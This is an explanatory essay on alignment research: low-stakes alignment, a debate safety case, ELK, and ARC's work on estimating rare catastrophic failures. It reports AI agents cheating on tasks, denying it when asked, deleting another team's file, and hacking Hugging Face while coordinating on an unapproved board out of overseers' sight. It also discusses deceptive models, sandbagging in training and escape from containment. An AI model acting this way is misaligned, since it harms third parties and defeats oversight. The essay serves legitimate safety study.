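The assumption of a perfect objective is much less realistic, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later. Christiano therefore lowered the goal from matching the aligned model on every possible sequence of events to matching it in subjective expectation, given what one can reasonably believe at the time. He didn't think this changed the basic picture. But someone has to work out those expectations, and the AI may understand the situation better than the people scoring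 its decisions.

The derivation also needs the training process to keep working. Shah noted that the low-stakes assumption rules out an AI that takes over training or alters its own reward directly, but not one that slowly changes its designers' preferences. Christiano regarded the assumption as a plausible empirical claim about some real problems. Whether it is true of a particular deployment depends on security and how soon people notice that something is wrong.

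### A safety case built on the setting

The debate paper by Buhl and colleagues makes the most detailed use of the low-stakes setting. Geoffrey Irving, one of its four authors, had worked with Christiano at OpenAI. The paper presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The system here is a slightly superhuman AI that does AI research inside the company that built it and might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results.

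The agent works in an offline data center. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the data center. The argument for safety has four parts:

1. Training has taught the model to play a debate game well.
2. A model that plays the game well gives false answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the model is in use.
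4. At that error rate, the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Online training supports the third claim and works much as Christiano proposed. Two copies of the model debate whether each answer or action is correct, and developers retrain the model on the results every k steps. Because training never ends, a model that behaves well only during training would never have a safe time to start misbehaving. Developers check the finished paper more strictly and use it only if it passes all of several debates.

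The fourth claim depends on low stakes. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible and ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. If the agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1 percent, we should expect about ten bad ones, so the argument works only if sabotage requires many more than ten. The resets are meant to stop the agent from accumulating bad actions across sessions, but they may not be enough if subtly misleading papers all mislead in the same direction.

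The largest gap is in the first claim. A model might avoid trying certain good strategies so that training never reinforces them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. Online training cannot correct this, because it learns only from what the model does. The paper concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It also states that the third and fourth claims both fail when a few errors can cause great harm. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, likewise notes that a bound on average regret in online training leaves single errors possible. One idea on the list is to apply similar training to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. ARC has taken up rare catastrophic failures as a separate research problem.

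*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) more broadly criticizes alignment safety cases for tending to justify a finished system, whereas older safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most, because the sketch specifies the training, the data center and the later monitoring together. But it works through only one of its three threats, research sabotage, and leaves malicious code and escape from the data center for later.

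### Is the low-stakes problem already solved?

In a retrospective review of Christiano's essay, a forum member wrote that researchers could consider low-stakes alignment solved, and hence outer alignment, as Christiano defines it, mostly solved. The reviewer didn't expect anything close to a formal proof, but thought existing techniques were good enough. The reviewer also pointed out, in support, that stories of AI disaster now rely more on deceptive systems that change the world abruptly.

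The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, offers a partial test. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8.

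The best results partly support the reviewer. If everyday work resembled the test, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about 8,000 of every million tasks, which many low-stakes uses could tolerate, but Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on 628,000. Some developers have evidently found ways to make cheating rare, and others have either not used them or not made them work.

But Gray Swan can only count cheating that it recognizes, so a low score provides little evidence about Christiano's hard case, where people approve of work they don't understand. There is also evidence that asking the model isn't enough. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. The reviewer's claim is plausible for tasks that people can check, at least with the best current models,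 but nobody has shown that it holds for other tasks.

### Stakes and latency in practice

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to keep stakes and latency small. During UK AISI cybersecurity tests, models took unauthorized actions against real people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for its model Claude Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

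Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Ignorance of the consequences alone therefore does not explain the attacks.

The other incident began inside OpenAI, where agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models, mainly an internal research model, that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unapproved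 message board. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack for several of those days.

That delay matters for Christiano's argument because developers cannot retrain a system on behavior they haven't noticed. Latency is also measured in decisions rather than days, and many copies working at once make many decisions in a day. Faisal gives figures of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. If we count each message as a decision and set the latency k at 70,000, Christiano's bound becomes useful only after about five billion decisions. The tighter bound for convex losses would need only about 70,000.

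Bad behavior can also spread between copies before anyone retrains them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. On a new problem, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen none. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated, so rejecting a bad output is a poor substitute for retraining the model that produced it.

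The evidence on stakes is less worrying, though not reassuring. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judged the immediate consequences of the Hugging Face attack limited, but thought similar behavior in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 misbehavior reports from users. An AI classifier rated about 79 percent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 percent severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people probably post dramatic cases more often, so we can't infer from these figures how common severe harm is. The reports do suggest that ordinary uses of AI agents include some high-stakes decisions.

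Both incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, so they are poor evidence about how often an office assistant would attack anyone. They are better evidence about containment, because OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working offline and escaped. The debate safety case relies on an offline data center to keep the stakes low, so its developers would have to show that their agent could not escape.

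## What the essays led to at the Alignment Research Center

ARC released its first major publication, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in December 2021. In it, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied the failure that had defeated all three proposals in *My research methodology*. In that failure, a model knows that someone has tampered with a camera, but the people judging its plans see only the camera's picture. They call the task of getting the model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

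### A round of builder and breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that guards a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery, and a network called the predictor forecasts the video that each plan would produce. The AI chooses among plans by how people rate these videos, as the unaligned benchmark does. A plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake may look as good on video as one that stops the thief.

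The researchers want to add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. One round of the game goes like this:

1. The builder proposes to train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people are sure what happened. The hope is that honest answers carry over to hard cases.
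2. The breaker describes a test case. The predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities, and people reason with a different one.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce. This "direct translator" finds the variables that correspond to the human idea of where the diamond is, and reports what they say.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. This "human simulator" works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe, and reports that.
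5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible.

Both reporters answer every easy question correctly, so they get the same loss, and nobody knows which one gradient descent would find. They differ only when a plan fools the viewers. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The builder has no good argument here, so the breaker wins and the builder has to propose something else. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator copies those mistakes and even gets a lower loss than the direct translator.

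Christiano and colleagues play many more rounds, including these:

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's answer |
| --- | --- |
| The person who operated the vault labels the data, since that person knows the plan | The reporter reasons as well as anyone can with human concepts, and misses attacks that use physics people don't know |
| AI assistants extend what people understand | Gradient descent may acquire some knowledge more cheaply than assistants can explain it |
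| Training penalizes complicated reporters | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complicated than simulating a person |
| Training penalizes inconsistent answers across many cases | The reporter learns to pass the consistency checks |

The last proposal came closest to exposing the human simulator. Suppose an innocent-looking action leads to camera tampering 49 percent of the time, while the vault actually protects the diamond 1 percent of the time. The predictor then gives the diamond about a 50 percent chance of looking safe. A person who doesn't know that the action leads to tampering considers tampering and real protection equally likely explanations, so the human simulator reports each in about 25 percent of cases. But it reports both together in only about 0.5 percent of cases, compared with the 6 percent or so we would expect if the two were unrelated. A person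 could look for odd patterns like this and penalize them. The breaker answers that a more capable reporter could learn which patterns people look for and adjust its answers.

The researchers were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress toward either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. By the end of 2022 ARC had found a new approach, but this was less progress than its researchers had hoped for. It did not find a solution, and by 2024 it had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the report.

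Christiano and colleagues explain the value of ELK in terms of outer and inner alignment, not high and low stakes. They thought a solution could be part of a plan for building a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximize. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano had chosen to work on this problem first, so ELK seems to continue that program, though this is an inference. He and his colleagues also warned that a system trained on such a reward might behave well in training and catastrophically in use. They hoped the techniques for solving ELK would also help prevent this, since in both cases training has to favor an honest model over a dishonest one with the same loss.

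### The turn to heuristic explanations

In 2021, the researchers were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because it exposes relationships the predictor already uses, while a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that fits the video. Researchers might be able to tell the two apart by tracing these reasons, but they could not yet define what a reason is.

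In 2022 ARC began to look for a mathematical definition of what it now calls heuristic explanations, which show why a calculation gives the result it does without meeting the standard of a proof. Mathematicians use such arguments informally. For example, near a large number N, roughly one number in ln N is prime. If we treat n and n + 2 as independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln N)². The sum of these chances over all n is infinite, so we should expect infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. In fact n and n + 2 are not quite independent, since n + 2 is odd whenever n is, but a better argument can correct for this.

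ARC hopes that every surprising behavior of a neural network has an explanation of this kind and that a computer can find it. Another program would use the explanation, so nobody would need to understand it, and it might be as large as the network. In the vault example, the explanation might account for why the camera usually shows a diamond. If a new plan also leads to a picture of a diamond but the usual explanation doesn't account for that picture, the program would raise an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

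In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the whole program. He names two central problems, ELK and "alignment robustness", which means that a system keeps trying to do what people want on inputs unlike its training data. Hilton calls "high-stakes alignment" a slightly more formal variant of alignment robustness. Heuristic explanations are meant to help with both.

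A commenter objected that the very large structure in Hilton's map rests on one undefended assumption, and compared this to deriving all of physics from cellular automata. Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda so far and admitted that his reply did not fully rebut it. He also thought ARC had spent too much effort on overly specific definitions of an explanation.

### Estimating failures that tests never show

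Suppose a model causes a disaster on one input in a billion. The chance that a million random tests show no disaster is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.999

If a model causes a disaster on about one request in a billion, developers would need about three billion tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. If the model handled a billion requests a day, it would cause about one disaster daily. Continued training can't prevent the first disaster, because there is nothing to learn from until it happens.

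Developers can instead search for inputs that cause failure, which is called red-teaming. But a model might misbehave only when a cryptographic function of its input produces a certain secret value, and no practical search would find such an input. An estimator could still treat the function's output as random and calculate how often that value should come up. ARC calls this low probability estimation.

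The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how knowing a model's structure can help. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so developers would need about 10¹⁸ random tests to measure it directly. If they know the structure, they can measure each condition separately with about three million tests in all. This works only if the conditions really are independent. A scheming model might bring about all three at once, and the estimate would then be far too low.

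In 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried low probability estimation on small language models. ARC reported that the method inspired by heuristic explanations beat naive sampling but did not beat methods based on red-teaming. This result is modest because developers would otherwise use red-teaming to look for rare failures. ARC argues for continuing the work because red-teaming fails in some theoretical cases.

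### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC reorganized its research around a more precise conjecture, the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, a mechanistic estimator given a suitable explanation of a network can predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same computing time. An estimator is mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that unobserved outputs resemble observed ones.

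Suppose a network has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the only explanation we have suggests an average output of 0. We run 100 inputs and get 1 every time. A sampling method estimates the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator uses the 100 observed outputs but still assumes 0 for the other inputs, so its estimate is 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. It would estimate 1 only if given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. Such a low estimate seems perverse for an ordinary network, but a deceptive model might behave well on every input that developers try and still misbehave on others.

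In a first version of the principle, the explanation could simply state the right answer. The Alignment Research Center therefore requires one explanation, no longer than roughly the size of the network, to help with randomly chosen questions c. If G(c) is the estimate and M(c, x) the network's output on a random input x, the condition is

E_c[(G(c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

Here E is an average, Var measures how much the output varies, and ε sets the precision. The right-hand side is the error we would expect from 1/ε² random samples, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 samples. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit.

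The principle is useful only if someone can find the explanation. ARC conjectures that a second algorithm, running alongside training, could build it in about the same time as training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC calls a small expense for avoiding catastrophe. This standard is looser than Christiano's in 2021, which allowed only a slight extra cost.

### The result on random networks

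The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proved a first important case in 2026. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes work by Hilton, Christiano and several colleagues on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that pass numbers through successive layers. The networks are untrained and have random weights, and the task is to estimate their average output on random inputs.

The algorithm starts with the known statistics of the inputs, such as their means and how they vary together, and uses the weights to estimate these statistics after each layer without running the network. For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach precision ε. The new algorithm takes at most time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with the width.

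In experiments on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. They did even better on rare events. With a budget equivalent to a million samples, the algorithm could sometimes estimate a probability of one in a hundred million to within 30 percent, while a million samples would probably not include the event at all.

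The algorithm often takes longer than sampling on a real computer, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made no serious attempt to optimize it for the hardware. It also scales less well with depth. Its biggest limitation is that it relies on the weights being random. Training can create complicated relationships that the algorithm leaves out, and ARC does not yet know how to find and track them. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. It expects the inductive step, which would update the explanation after each step of training, to be much harder.

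### Doubts about the plan

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical. In 2025 he put the full plan's chance of working at about zero, and said people at ARC usually put it at 10 to 20 percent. He thought a useful technique might still come out of the plan.

Matolcsi's greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside a model. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words appear together in its training data, and analyzing the weights will not reveal why Obama became president. ARC would have to accept such facts as given. But if it also accepts as given that a model behaves well whenever someone tests it, the method explains nothing about deception. Matolcsi saw no way to decide which facts ARC should accept and which it should have to explain.

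He also doubted that a program searching for explanations would focus on the right ones. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth without having learned that gravity explains both. The program could use up all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the part of the model that plans a betrayal.

Hilton conceded in reply that no realistic use of the method can avoid the problem of unexplained facts, and thought ARC should work on it alongside the rest. Christiano answered in 2026 that the plan had changed, and that ARC now wants to explain everything about a purely computational system and accept only facts about the outside data as given, preferably simple ones. It takes very little information to state that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself.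 He also thought ARC no longer had to choose which details to explain. A single explanation about as large as the network would describe its learned structure, and the estimator would work out the remaining details as needed.

This is a clearer answer than Matolcsi had when he worked at ARC, but it is still a plan. Christiano acknowledged that the plan makes the early steps more ambitious. ARC cannot test his proposal for outside data until it can explain networks that learned purely computational tasks. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge it.

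Cryptography poses another difficulty. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), speaking for himself in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms, so developers would have to use the method from the start. Matolcsi had pointed out that a company might want to keep building on an old model, and that ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new one.

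Winer also admits that ARC has recently spent very little time on what a model should be aligned to, and considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. Even a perfect estimator needs a definition of which outcomes count as bad. Users' future selves could decide the hard questions, but an AI could influence what those future selves think. Distinguishing a good world from one that people only believe is good is another form of the vault problem. Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to help with that, but Winer reports that ARC has mostly set it aside for now and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture.

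### From low stakes to high stakes

These accounts suggest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works mainly on preventing rare disasters, the half of the problem that Christiano postponed in 2021. It concentrates on estimating how often a model would set off a "catastrophe detector", a program that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not. ARC acknowledges that a smarter model could fool the detector, but mostly leaves that problem out of its discussion.

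ARC does not describe its history this way in these accounts, and it has not given up on the low-stakes half of the problem. Christiano still hopes to use explanations to define a better loss function, and the same explanations might eventually help with ELK. But he started with low stakes partly because he could state that problem precisely. The matching sampling principle now gives ARC a fairly precise problem connected to rare failures, which may be part of why ARC shifted its attention to them.

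### Christiano's return and his estimates

When Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, he described ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he considers less likely than not. Mathematicians have done this by hand for thousands of results, and ARC hopes that gradient descent can do it for neural networks.

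Christiano puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30 percent. A commenter asked how these methods could hold up when Christiano himself says current models are not aligned. He explained that methods break down, in his sense, when developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He added that AI might still take over in the other 70–80 percent of cases because developers apply workable methods badly, and called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

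Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's next few years of work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He doesn't expect researchers to find better methods by watching current ones fail. He thinks a model that hacks Hugging Face for reward differs from one that tries to take over a government mainly in how capable it is.

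Christiano thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He does not think most of the field should follow him. He now believes that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and that the large majority of alignment work should go toward building it, with a little effort left for the most promising new methods.
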